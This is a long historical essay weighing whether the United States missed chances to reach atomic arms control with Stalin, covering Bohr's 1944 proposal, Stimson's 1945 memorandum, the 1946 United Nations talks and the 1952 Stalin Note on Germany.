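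In this counterfactual, Roosevelt, or someone speaking for him, tells Stalin about the bomb in 1944. But in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised not to pass on information about the bomb without each other's consent, so Roosevelt needed Churchill's approval or had to break his word to his closest ally. Churchill wanted the bomb as a means of dealing with the Soviet Union after the war. *Churchill's Bomb*, a London Review of Books review of Graham Farmelo's book, describes the reasons for Britain's atomic history as "massively contingent" on personal relations, especially Churchill's with his advisers and with Roosevelt. But Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, sympathised with Bohr and had already failed to interest Churchill in a wider discussion, so a better meeting between Bohr and Churchill in May would hardly have been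 enough.

Historians disagree about how much Roosevelt would have had to change. Some believe that he was sincere with Bohr and changed his mind at Hyde Park, in which case a small change might have been enough. Bernstein thinks Roosevelt was practising "genial deception". Roosevelt never acted on Bohr's ideas or discussed them with interest with any adviser, and in June 1944 he had agreed with Churchill to control the supply of uranium and thorium ores. Bush's memorandum also fits Bernstein's reading. Bush understood Roosevelt to say that he had claimed to know nothing about the subject when Frankfurter raised it, which is hard to reconcile with Frankfurter's account of their conversation.

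Roosevelt came closer to approaching the Soviets in March 1945, when he told the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that the time had come to tell them how far the work had gone. He died a month later. Supposing that he lived until the summer changes history less than supposing that he changed his mind in August 1944, but Bernstein suspects that Roosevelt would have used the bomb to extract concessions.

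Wartime secrecy also kept Roosevelt from hearing other views. He settled post-war atomic policy with Churchill without consulting Bush or Bush's deputy, James Conant, or telling them what he had signed. On 22 September Bush worried that too close a partnership with Britain would harm relations with Russia, but he kept quiet because Cherwell was in the room. Freer discussion would have brought this worry to the president earlier, though not necessarily Bohr's proposal. On 31 December Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Roosevelt that they should not take the Soviets into their confidence without "a real quid pro quo". Roosevelt said he thought he agreed.

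Bohr's proposal raises a problem of cotenability, because his reasoning depends on a friendly approach with no conditions attached. To make such an approach in 1944, Roosevelt would have had to overrule Churchill, disregard Stimson and give up a bargaining advantage he was carefully preserving. Washington was more likely to offer information in return for concessions, and Bohr's own argument gives reasons to expect that offer to fail.

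### What Moscow already knew

Stalin would already have heard of the project. David Holloway, a Stanford historian and the author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives most of the following chronology in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The detail about June 1945 comes from a 1995 review of his book in The New York Review of Books.

| Date | What reached Moscow | What Soviet leaders did |
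|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | A report by the MAUD committee of British physicists, who had concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium | Nothing at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected disinformation. |
| 1942 | Information about German work on a bomb | On 28 September Stalin signed a directive to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible. |
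| Late 1942 | No major new source | The physicist Igor Kurchatov read the MAUD report, judged it the work of very good physicists, and began recruiting slowly. |
| 1944 to June 1945 | Reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb | Beria took charge in late 1944. In May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. |
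| July 1945 | Agents' reports of a test planned for 10 July with an expected yield of 5 kilotons | Someone apparently briefed Stalin shortly before he met Truman and Churchill at Potsdam. |

It is less clear whether Moscow expected the Americans to use the bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, includes a report from Fuchs that the Americans planned to use it against Japan if the test succeeded. In 2018 Holloway said that Hiroshima came as a shock and that he had seen no documents showing Moscow knew of the plan.

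Roosevelt and Stimson knew about Soviet spying but underestimated it. Stimson warned the president in September 1943 that agents were sending vital secrets to Russia. Yet in December 1944, three years after the MAUD report reached Moscow, he still believed they had obtained no "real knowledge" of the bomb project.

### How Stalin might have responded

Soviet espionage supports Bohr's case in one respect. Stalin already knew of the project through his spies, so a general statement from Roosevelt would have revealed almost nothing. The leaders' silence did not keep the secret from him, and it gave him reason to think that his allies meant to use the bomb against Soviet interests. Three Soviet participants at Potsdam recalled that after Truman told Stalin of a powerful new weapon, Stalin spoke of speeding up the Soviet project or of American plans to shape the post-war settlement. These accounts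 come from memoirs, however, and describe his reaction to a brief remark in 1945, not to the silence of 1944.

Because of Soviet espionage, Stalin would have learned little from being told about the bomb, except that his allies had decided to stop hiding it. Holloway thinks he would probably have taken the news as a threat, since it meant "we have something you don't have". It might also have brought forward the crash programme that Stalin ordered after Hiroshima, because Beria still distrusted the intelligence reports and a statement from Roosevelt would have confirmed them.

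Bohr also needed Stalin to see the bomb as a danger to every nation. But before Hiroshima, Stalin treated the bomb as a modest research project, and the Soviet effort employed perhaps a thousand people in early 1945. He was therefore least likely to see the point of an agreement when Bohr thought trust was easiest to win. Stalin recognized the bomb's importance after Hiroshima, but by then the United States had a monopoly on it.

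Bohr's hope that scientists could open the way also looks doubtful. Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist he knew well, invited him by letter to the Soviet Union after hearing of his escape to Sweden. The letter reached Bohr in London only in the spring of 1944, and he and the British secret service thought it might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project. In November 1945 a Soviet visitor named Terletsky brought Bohr 22 questions prepared by Soviet atomic scientists, and Beria reported on the mission to Stalin. This account comes from a partisan source, a letter to The New York Review of Books defending the memoirs of a Soviet intelligence officer, but the letter cites documents from the Russian State Archive.

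### How historians judge the chance

Holloway says he began his research "very much of the Niels Bohr view" but came to reject it. He concludes in his book that "Even if Stalin had been informed, he would still have wanted a bomb". Soviet documents, including Kurchatov's written assessment of the British intelligence, support his account of what Moscow knew and how slowly the project moved. But because nobody made the offer, Holloway's judgement of how Stalin would have answered is an inference from Stalin's conduct, much of it after Hiroshima, when years of silence and the use of the bomb may already have hardened Stalin's attitude.

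Sherwin wrote before any of this Soviet evidence was available, and his strongest evidence concerns Washington, which does little to support his claim. In a 1973 article he observed that Roosevelt did nothing to explore Soviet cooperation, despite the worries he expressed. The 1976 reviewer called Sherwin's alternative "little more than a retrospective pious hope" and complained that he had neglected Stalin's character. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, also found nothing in Stalin's behaviour to give "any shred of hope", but he too was writing without Soviet records. Aaserud, who researches Bohr's political work, describes the failed meetings without estimating whether Stalin would have agreed.

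The strong claim is therefore doubtful at several steps. Roosevelt was unlikely to approach Stalin as Bohr wanted, and Stalin was unlikely to give up building his own bomb or let inspectors into Soviet factories.

The weak claim is much easier to defend, even judged by what the leaders knew in 1944. They knew that Soviet agents were at work, and Bohr had told them that physicists everywhere understood the principles. Bernstein suggests, without direct evidence, that they feared Soviet questions and demands for a share in the project, but they could have refused such demands. Holloway still thinks that telling Stalin openly at Potsdam, as Truman's own advisers had recommended, would have been "a better move" and might have eased some of the bitterness that followed.

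## Henry Stimson's September 1945 proposal for a direct approach to Moscow

In December 1944 Henry Stimson advised Roosevelt not to confide in the Soviets about the bomb without getting something in return. By September 1945 he had changed his mind and urged Roosevelt's successor, Truman, to make Moscow an offer. Because Stimson was still secretary of war, his idea received more consideration than Bohr's. Truman read it, the cabinet debated it, and members wrote to the president about it afterwards. Historians can therefore see fairly well how near Washington came to trying it. It is harder to establish how Moscow would have answered, although Stalin's private cables from the same weeks have survived.

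### The offer and the reasons for it

Stimson was nearly 78 and recovering from a small heart attack when he drafted his plan after Hiroshima with his assistant secretary, John McCloy (Chace, 1996, *Sharing the Atom Bomb*). He had earlier thought of the bomb as a "master card" for settling post-war disputes, and at the Potsdam conference in July he had discussed with Truman whether America could safely share it with a police state. In the letter he sent with his memorandum of 11 September (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*), he wrote that he still wanted the Soviet Union to become freer. But he now thought that Moscow would so resent this as a condition that both freedom and control of the bomb would become less likely.

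He proposed that the United States, after talking to the British, should go straight to Moscow with an offer on these lines:

- The United States would stop improving and manufacturing bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same.
- It would impound the bombs it already had if all three governments agreed that none would use one in war without the consent of the others.
- The three might also share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy.

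France and China could join later, and the arrangement could eventually become part of the United Nations.

Stimson reasoned that the Soviets would have the bomb within four to twenty years whatever Washington did. The date mattered less to him than whether they would be cooperative partners when they got it. Britain already shared in the project, so leaving Moscow out would set an Anglo-American bloc against it and provoke "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He warned that if the Americans went on negotiating about other matters with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and a later agreement would be much harder to reach. He admitted that an early approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might speed up the Soviet bomb a little, but he thought delay was riskier.

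Stimson stressed above all that the proposal must come from the United States. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a scheme from a conference full of small states, and would be less likely to respond sincerely after a series of implied threats.

The plan had two large flaws. Stimson did not say how anyone would check that the others had stopped work. A freeze in September 1945 would also have left the United States with a proven design and working factories, while the Soviet Union had neither. Moscow would have given up the chance to catch up in return for a promise about bombs that stayed on American soil. Stimson also weakened his warning about delay by advising Truman to act "just as soon as our immediate political considerations make it appropriate", which anyone who preferred to wait could use to justify waiting.

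### The cabinet debate of 21 September

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, wanted to wait. He told McCloy that the Russians were sensitive only to power and that he would do better at the coming meeting of foreign ministers in London with the bomb "in his hip pocket". The meeting opened on the day Stimson dated his memorandum. On 12 September Stimson and Truman read the memorandum through together, and Truman agreed that they must take Russia into their confidence. He asked Stimson to put the case to the cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office.

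The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), the official notes, records six people agreeing with Stimson outright, including Dean Acheson, sitting in for Byrnes, and Robert Patterson, soon to succeed Stimson. Three opposed him. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, asked whether America would give everything and receive nothing, and recalled that the country had scrapped much of its navy after the previous war. The attorney general wanted to keep carrying "a big stick". Three others favoured a six-month delay.

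These numbers probably overstate the support for Stimson's plan, because the people who agreed with him may have been agreeing to much less than he had written down. In the notes, Stimson talks about scientific secrets that cannot be kept, and nobody mentions stopping production or impounding bombs. Truman told the meeting that they were considering only an exchange of scientific knowledge. Acheson thought the discussion "unworthy of the subject" because, as Chace explains, it turned into an argument over whether to "give" Moscow the bomb.

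A garbled version of Stimson's proposal reached the newspapers at once. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* relayed a New York Times report that the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, had proposed revealing the secret of the bomb to Russia. Tom Connally, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called for complete secrecy.

Truman asked for written opinions. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson endorsed Stimson's terms in full, including the offer to stop making the weapon, and pointed out that they did not involve revealing how to build it. Acheson also wrote in favour. According to a summary in the NonPro Archive's *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he filled a gap in Stimson's proposal by asking for "adequate inspection" as part of a mutual renunciation. He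 also wanted the president to prepare Congress and the public, and he saw no need to tell the Soviets much beyond what Washington had already published. Chace quotes his warning that the joint work of the United States, Britain and Canada must look to Moscow like "unanswerable evidence of an Anglo-American combination against them". James Forrestal, the navy secretary, opposed the proposal because he thought the secret belonged to the American people and doubted that anyone could trust the Soviets.

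### What Truman did instead

Truman's message to Congress on 3 October borrowed Acheson's reasoning, and Acheson's assistant had drafted its opening. In it, Truman called for an international arrangement to renounce the bomb, if possible, and warned of a desperate armament race. But he proposed to talk first with Britain and Canada, and then with other nations. A few days later he told reporters in Tennessee that he would not share the know-how, and that if the Soviets caught up they would have to do it "on their own hook".

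Byrnes had tried to keep international talks out of the message. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record him saying on 10 October that Washington must first see whether it could work out a decent peace. Stimson had argued for talks first, because he thought no decent peace was possible while the bomb stood between the two countries. Much of the later argument among historians is about which of them was right.

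Byrnes raised a stronger objection at a meeting on 23 October. According to the US State Department's minutes, Oppenheimer had come to tell him that someone should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes asked Oppenheimer whether full inspection was possible in the Soviet Union when American representatives could hardly travel around Romania and Bulgaria. Oppenheimer conceded that the situation was "pretty bad". Patterson still thought Stimson's approach was sound.

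In August the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, had thought that he, Truman and Stalin should consult. By November, when he and the Canadian prime minister came to Washington, he preferred to take the matter to the United Nations, and the three governments agreed to do so. Nobody at the conference suggested talking to Moscow first, so the plan now had the international form that Stimson had most wanted to avoid.

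A direct approach by Truman would have required a smaller departure from actual events than one by Roosevelt in 1944. Truman had accepted the idea in conversation, six people at the cabinet table backed some version of it, and a channel was open. Stalin left Moscow in October for a long holiday on the Black Sea and received almost nobody. Pechatnov (1999) relates in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will* that Stalin made an exception for the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, who brought him a personal message from Truman. They talked about Japan and the peace treaties, and Truman could have sent a message about the bomb in the same way.

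Much more would have had to change for Truman to offer everything in Stimson's memorandum. He had told reporters that the know-how was staying in America, his secretary of state opposed the plan, and its main advocate had retired. Chace quotes McGeorge Bundy's judgement that Truman was "not an initiator but a chooser", and after September nobody in high office pressed him to offer Stimson's full terms.

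### The Moscow conference of December 1945

Byrnes partly tested Stimson's approach in December, when he went to Moscow to meet the British and Soviet foreign ministers. The London meeting had ended on 2 October without agreement. In Moscow he asked the Soviets to support a United Nations commission on atomic energy. They accepted almost at once, insisting only that it answer to the Security Council, where each great power had a veto. James Conant, Byrnes's scientific adviser on the trip, wrote that to everyone's surprise the Russians "didn't argue or talk back". When Molotov joked at a Kremlin reception about Conant carrying an atomic bomb in his pocket, Stalin cut him short and said the matter was too serious for jokes.

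Those who believe there was a missed opportunity can point to Moscow's quick agreement when Byrnes went there and proposed a body to discuss atomic control. But he had asked for very little, since his proposal did not address who would stop building what. Pechatnov's documents show that Moscow counted its consent as one of several concessions in a bargain that favoured it overall, chiefly because the West moved towards recognising the Soviet-backed governments in Bulgaria and Romania.

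Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko study the Soviet side of this decision in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). According to Bischof's review of the book, *The Nuclear Age* (2010), they found that Stalin listened to a relatively moderate diplomat, Maxim Litvinov, and gave way on international control. They conclude that he wanted only a "semblance of cooperation", because the Soviet veto would let him halt the talks at any time. The conference is therefore fair evidence that Stalin would have agreed to talks in September, but almost no evidence that he would have agreed to stop work on the bomb.

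Byrnes's modest request also caused trouble in Washington. Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on the foreign relations committee, called the result "one more American giveaway". Shortly before the conference, according to cabinet notes at the Truman Library, Patterson complained that a committee of Congress had leaked nearly all of his secret testimony about the bomb. A Democratic senator at the same meeting opposed giving the Russians anything. An offer to impound the country's only atomic bombs would have met a far worse reaction than this proposal to set up a commission.

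### The United Nations talks of 1946

The 1946 talks tested actual terms, starting from a report that Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power authority, completed in March with much help from Oppenheimer. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous stage of atomic production. If a country opened its own mine or plant, that would itself be evidence of a violation, so the scheme relied less on policing than a simple ban would have.

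Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position. According to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Baruch added inspection backed by sanctions that no power could veto. He spoke on 14 June, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a rival proposal. The two sides disagreed over three points.

| Point in dispute | American position | Soviet position |
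|---|---|---|
| Stages | Control comes first, and the United States disposes of its bombs only once it is working | All states ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and control follows |
| Inspection | An international body has wide access to each country's territory and plants | Nothing definite in June, then inspection under the Security Council from November |
| Veto | No power may veto the punishment of a violator | The veto stays |

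Baruch and Gromyko each proposed a sequence that would have left the other side exposed. Baruch's would have let the Americans keep their bombs while inspectors visited Soviet laboratories, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own. Chace records that Stalin hinted at a way out in September, but Baruch was not inclined to negotiate and pressed for a vote. At the end of the year, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

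Supporters of Stimson's idea can reasonably say that the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan doesn't show how Moscow would have responded to Stimson's offer, which, unlike Baruch's, contained no sanctions and left the veto alone. Craig and Radchenko agree that the Baruch Plan was a poor test of Soviet willingness to cooperate, and think Washington never meant it as something Moscow could accept. Oppenheimer called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

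The dispute over inspection is harder to dismiss. Any promise to stop making bombs needs some means of checking, whoever proposes it, and Acheson had said so in September 1945. Soviet leaders resisted intrusive inspection for decades, so a supporter of the strong claim must explain why Stalin would have admitted inspectors in the autumn of 1945. The usual explanation is that he would have been less suspicious then, which restates Stimson's warning that delay would increase Soviet distrust. The talks of 1946 cannot refute this explanation because they came after the delay.

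This is also the episode from which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw lessons for governing later technologies.

### What the Soviet records show

Historians of this case have several kinds of Soviet documents, which vary considerably in value. The dates below show when the documents were written and when historians could read them.

| Evidence | Written | Available to historians | Kind |
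|---|---|---|---|
| Decree setting up a committee on the bomb | 20 August 1945 | 1990s | Secret government order |
| Stalin's cables to Molotov in London | September 1945 | 1999 | Private instructions |
| Cables between Stalin and Molotov on inspection | November 1946 | 2020 | Private instructions about a public proposal |
| Gromyko's remark that Stalin would have kept the bomb | About forty years after the talks | 2009 | A participant's recollection |

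The decree is the strongest of these pieces of evidence. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, notes that Stalin signed it two weeks after Hiroshima, putting Beria in charge of what was now a crash programme. That programme was three weeks old when Stimson finished his memorandum. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes Stalin's promise to the physicist Igor Kurchatov: "Ask for whatever you like." The arms race Stimson warned about had therefore already begun, as he half suspected, and his offer could have stopped it but not prevented it. The decree shows that Stalin wanted a bomb while only America had one, but not what he would have done if America had offered to stop, because nobody had made that offer when he signed it.

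Stalin's cables to Molotov during the London conference are the evidence closest in time to Stimson's proposal, and because they were private, Stalin had only Molotov to impress. At the start of the conference the two men seemed to expect agreements like those of the war years, and in mid-September Stalin approved a goodwill visit to the United States by Marshal Zhukov. On 21 September, the day of the cabinet debate in Washington, he angrily rebuked Molotov for giving ground on procedure. Six days later he told him to show "absolute adamancy" even if the Americans offered concessions, and after the conference he called off Zhukov's visit. This seems to support Stimson, since Byrnes had gone to London counting on the bomb as leverage and Stalin had become less willing to compromise. Holloway thinks Stalin was stubborn because he feared that seeming weak would invite more pressure.

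One exchange in these cables suggests how Stalin might have received an unexpected American offer. On 20 September Byrnes proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for twenty to twenty-five years, which should have appealed to a country that Germany had just devastated. Molotov wanted to support it, but Stalin told him it was a trick with four purposes, including distracting Moscow from Japan and securing America an equal role in Europe. The treaty isn't an exact parallel to Stimson's offer, since it threatened Stalin's position in Germany, whereas the offer would have limited a weapon that worried him. Even so, Stalin was assuming the worst about American motives in the same week that the cabinet was discussing how to win his trust.

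The third group of documents seems at first to show a real opening. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway's commentary on cables from Stalin's personal files, reports that Molotov wrote on 7 November 1946 to suggest adding a clause to the Soviet proposals calling for permanent international control with "special inspection bodies". Stalin approved it two days later and asked only that inspection of atomic energy be kept separate from inspection of other arms, because atomic inspection would have to be permanent.

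Stalin accepted the word "inspection" in private as well as in public. But according to Molotov's cable, he did so because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for saying nothing about control. A scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, had made the same complaint to Molotov and Beria in October. The new bodies would also have come under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Holloway reads the cables as an effort to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly by offering a reasoned alternative, and he doubts that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The cables do show that officials could argue for a more flexible line and that Stalin would sometimes adopt it, but none of them discusses slowing the bomb programme.

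Gromyko's recollection is the most direct evidence, but also the weakest. He said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. He knew the Soviet leadership well, but he was looking back after four decades of arms race, and he had conducted the failed talks himself, so he had some reason to think nobody could have succeeded. He added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so his certainty assumes that the Americans kept theirs. His testimony therefore doesn't help settle whether Stimson's offer to impound the bombs would have counted as giving them up.

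### The case that Washington lost a real chance

Chace makes the fullest argument that an opportunity was lost. He believes that the two powers "might well have reached an agreement" if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson, and that the Cold War would then have been substantially different, with less confrontation after Stalin's death. In *The Lost Peace*, Robert Dallek imagines Truman inviting Stalin to a new summit after Hiroshima, expressing reluctance to build more bombs and asking him to join in banning them. Kimball (2023), in *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now*, writes more loosely of post-war "policy missteps" that made the arms race possible.

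These arguments depend on Stalin's decision of August 1945 having been reversible. Chace concedes that Stalin was determined to have the bomb for as long as the United States had it, but argues that his views could have changed. He offers no Soviet evidence for this and wrote before historians could read most of the cables described above. Dallek's book is no stronger on this point. The reviewer in Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* notes that it relies entirely on secondary sources and asks whether its alternatives were even remotely possible. A summit would have brought the leaders together sooner, but Truman had met Stalin at Potsdam only weeks before, and a second meeting would still have required terms to discuss.

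Chace mentions terms that avoid the difficulty. The great powers might have agreed on a fixed number of bombs for each, so Stalin's determination to build one would not have prevented a deal. Cheating would also have mattered less, because a few hidden weapons count for little among states that openly hold some. But nobody in Washington was proposing this in 1945. Chace imagines Roosevelt proposing it had he lived longer, and admits that it would have been very hard to sell to the public. His version of the claim makes Soviet agreement more plausible but American agreement less so. His prediction about the years after 1953 is also too many years and decisions removed from the first step for anyone to say much about it.

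### The case that there was nothing to lose

Holloway has the same doubts about 1945 as about 1944, and thinks Stalin would have wanted the bomb in any case. Craig and Radchenko reach the same conclusion about the talks for different reasons, and blame both governments. According to a 2009 *Times Higher Education* review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, they argue that neither state could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat. Effective control would have required both to surrender sovereignty to something like an international government, and neither was willing. The reviewer adds that there were "no Henry Stimsons in Moscow".

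The documents mostly support the reviewer's view. Litvinov, Skobeltsyn and at times Molotov favoured a more flexible manner, but the available records do not show any of them suggesting that the Soviet Union stop work on the bomb.

Craig and Radchenko also argue that the American public made a generous offer impossible. They rely heavily on the case of Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa whose defection exposed a spy ring in Canada, and say it became "political suicide" for Truman to trust Moscow. But the affair became public only in early 1946, so it helps to explain Baruch's hard terms better than Truman's caution the previous autumn. Connally and Vandenberg were already hostile in 1945, though a president who had just won the war might have overcome their opposition.

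The figure of 1 per cent can also be doubted. It makes sense if nobody is supposed to have any bombs and one hidden weapon could be decisive. But Holloway writes that in the first five years after the war, neither side's military planners thought the bomb would win a world war by itself. If they were right about their own weapons, a small risk of cheating should have been easier to bear than Craig and Radchenko suggest. Whatever the exact figure, though, Craig and Radchenko's position requires only that Stalin would refuse real inspection and that Truman would refuse to stop without it, and there is good evidence for both.

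The strong claim therefore looks improbable, mainly because it is hard to find terms that both men would have signed. But it isn't refuted, because all the Soviet evidence reflects circumstances in which America had used the bomb, kept making it and offered nothing comparable to Stimson's freeze.

### Whether the approach was still worth making

Supporters of the weak claim need to show only that Truman had good reason to approach Moscow in September 1945 and little to lose by doing so.

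A direct approach would have put few secrets at risk. Acheson wanted to disclose nothing substantial, and Soviet spies had already passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, though Truman's advisers did not know how much the Soviets had learned. Asking might have weakened Byrnes's bargaining position in London, but he gained nothing there even though only the United States had the bomb. The political risk at home was more serious, as the row over the supposed Wallace plan had shown, and it would have depended on whether Truman kept the first contact private.

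How risky it seemed to wait depended on how long officials expected the atomic monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, expected the Soviets to need ten to twenty years. Byrnes said he felt closest to Groves's views, so a delay of a few months mattered little to him. According to Chace, most scientists expected three to five years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb after four, in August 1949. Blaming Byrnes for not knowing that date would be hindsight, but the government had both estimates in 1945, and Stimson and Patterson had told the president that the Soviets might need only four years.

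Opponents also had contemporary evidence on their side, since what Byrnes knew about Romania and Bulgaria gave him good grounds to doubt that inspectors could ever work freely in the Soviet Union. This was a reason to expect a refusal but not much of a reason against asking, because a refusal would have given Washington information it needed before it designed a plan for the United Nations. John Snyder, one of the three who wanted to wait six months, said at the cabinet meeting that they might use the subject "to find out how far we can depend on cooperation from other nations".

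In 1948 Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the failure, but he still criticised Washington for relying on the United Nations instead of engaging Moscow at the highest level. These judgements are compatible, and together they come close to the weak claim without the strong one. The weak claim is most convincing for a private conversation like the one Harriman could have begun in October. It is much less convincing for Stimson's complete offer, because Truman would have been proposing to halt American atomic work without an agreed way to check whether Stalin had halted his.

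## The Stalin Note of March 1952 on German unification

Truman never made the offer that Stimson proposed in 1945, so nobody can know how Stalin would have answered it. In March 1952 Moscow itself made a written offer on German unification, which the Western governments declined to explore. Historians know its terms but have argued ever since about whether Stalin meant them, and the argument has shifted as archives have opened.

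### What Moscow proposed

On 10 March 1952 the Soviet government sent notes to the United States, Britain and France, asking them to discuss a peace treaty with Germany urgently because seven years after the war there still was none. It enclosed a draft of the main terms. German History in Documents and Images' *Soviet Draft of a German Peace Treaty* (1952) gives the text, which comes down to this:

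- Germany becomes a single state again, within the borders of the Potsdam conference.
- All occupying forces leave within a year of the treaty's coming into force.
- Germany promises not to join any alliance directed against a country that fought it in the war.
- Germany may have an army, navy and air force for its own defence, and may make weapons for them.
- Germany's peaceful economy and foreign trade face no limits.
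- Democratic parties operate freely, but organisations "inimical to democracy and to the maintenance of peace" may not exist.
- Former soldiers and former Nazis have full civil rights unless they are serving a sentence for a crime.

The promise about alliances would have kept Germany out of both blocs, though the draft does not use the word "neutral". Allowing Germany an army was surprising because earlier Soviet proposals had stressed that it must stay disarmed.

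Other parts of the draft were vague. It called for an all-German government "expressing the will of the German people" but did not mention elections. It also did not specify who would decide which organisations were hostile to democracy, and the communist authorities in East Germany could easily have used that phrase against their opponents. The borders were also in dispute. The Potsdam conference had put the German lands east of the Oder and Neisse rivers under Polish and Soviet administration, an arrangement that Moscow treated as final but the Western governments did not.

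### The European army and the Western reply

After war broke out in Korea, Western governments wanted West German soldiers. The French government did not want a German army, so it proposed putting the soldiers into a common European one, and this plan grew into the European Defence Community. A companion agreement, the General Treaty, would end most of the occupation regime in West Germany. The negotiators were two months from signing both in March 1952, when the note proposed to the Germans a united country with its own army instead.

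The three Western powers replied on 25 March. They wanted to start with free elections throughout Germany, once a United Nations commission had confirmed that conditions in both halves allowed them. They also insisted that the resulting government must be free to choose its own associations, before and after a peace treaty. This contradicted the core of the Soviet proposal, because a Germany free to choose its allies could join the Western alliance.

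In its second note, on 9 April, Moscow agreed that the four powers should soon discuss free elections, but wanted the powers to supervise them instead of the United Nations. Bernd Bonwetsch and Sergei Kudryashov, writing in Zarusky's collection *Stalin und die Deutschen* (2006), think this note went further to meet Western demands than any earlier Soviet proposal. The two sides exchanged notes into the autumn but got no closer to a conference. In the summer, officials in Moscow tried out compromise wordings on the election commission, but the note Moscow sent was harsh. The Russian historian Alexei Filitov, in the same collection, suspects that Stalin vetoed the softer version.

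West Germany and its partners signed the General Treaty and the European Defence Community treaty on 26 and 27 May, and East Germany sealed its border with the West on the same days. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, thought that the West had won the "battle of the notes".

### Adenauer and his critics

Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, wanted the treaties signed without delay. In *Three Telegrams from U.S. High Commissioner John McCloy to Secretary of State*, McCloy (1952) reported that Adenauer considered the note chiefly an effort to disrupt his policy of binding the Federal Republic to the West. Adenauer believed that Germany had to prove its loyalty by flatly rejecting the note.

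Adenauer could reject the note even if he believed it was sincere. Some of his advisers who knew Russia well thought the Kremlin was serious, and that alarmed them. They expected a neutral Germany to begin with a status like Finland's or Sweden's and end as Moscow's junior partner, and they recalled the summer of 1939, when Stalin dropped his talks with Britain and France and made a pact with Hitler. Adenauer also argued that unity would come through Western strength, which made integration a condition of unification rather than an obstacle to it. In June he said that "no offer" from the Soviet Union could induce him to break away from the West.

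Flatly rejecting the note was awkward for the West German government because many voters still hoped for unity. One cabinet member complained that it would make the government look "more American than the Americans". Within the coalition, the vice-chancellor Franz Blücher, the minister Jakob Kaiser and the parliamentary leader Heinrich von Brentano wanted to explore the offer before making a final commitment. McCloy thought they were a small but growing group, and suspected that industrialists who wanted access to Eastern markets were backing Blücher. He reported that the idea of a national army had real appeal, and that some Germans were inclined to accept the loss of the eastern lands for the time being. Gustav Heinemann and Helene Wessel, who campaigned openly for neutrality, had attracted "far more attention than support".

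After the second Soviet note, Kurt Schumacher, the leader of the opposition Social Democrats, made the most careful case for talks. He asked Adenauer to establish whether the note offered a way to reunite Germany in freedom. If talks showed that it did not, everyone would at least know that the Federal Republic had done all it could. This is almost exactly the weak claim, and Schumacher made it without hindsight.

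### What the Western files show

The Western archives opened before the Soviet ones. In 1981 the German historian Hermann Graml, using American diplomatic documents among other sources, called the missed opportunity a legend. Britain's files for 1952 became available in 1983, and in 1985 Rolf Steininger published a large selection of British and American papers and argued that the opportunity had been real. He summarises his argument in *Rezension Peter Ruggenthaler (Hrsg.), Stalins großer Bluff* (Steininger), a review of a later book about the Soviet side.

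Steininger argues that the Western governments, after some hesitation, became convinced that Stalin was serious but did not want what he was offering. Officials at the French foreign ministry called a neutral Germany "very dangerous". To the three powers, a divided Germany with its larger part in the Western alliance seemed safer, so they hurried the treaties along to make this arrangement a fait accompli. Since Adenauer agreed with them, they had no reason to reconsider.

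Steininger defends only the weak claim, that the West wasted the chance to find out whether unification was possible. The title of his paperback, *Eine vertane Chance* ("A Wasted Chance"), could easily be mistaken for the strong claim, that the West wasted a chance of unification itself. But he writes that nobody can say whether there was a chance of reunification, because nobody explored the note.

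Historians usually reply that these files cannot show what Stalin intended. Filitov agrees with Steininger that the West should have negotiated, but says the documents Steininger published expose the double-dealing of Western leaders and contain no evidence of Stalin's intentions. Even Western officials disagreed about his motives. On 12 March McCloy called the note a "propaganda blast" with terms too exaggerated to be plausible.

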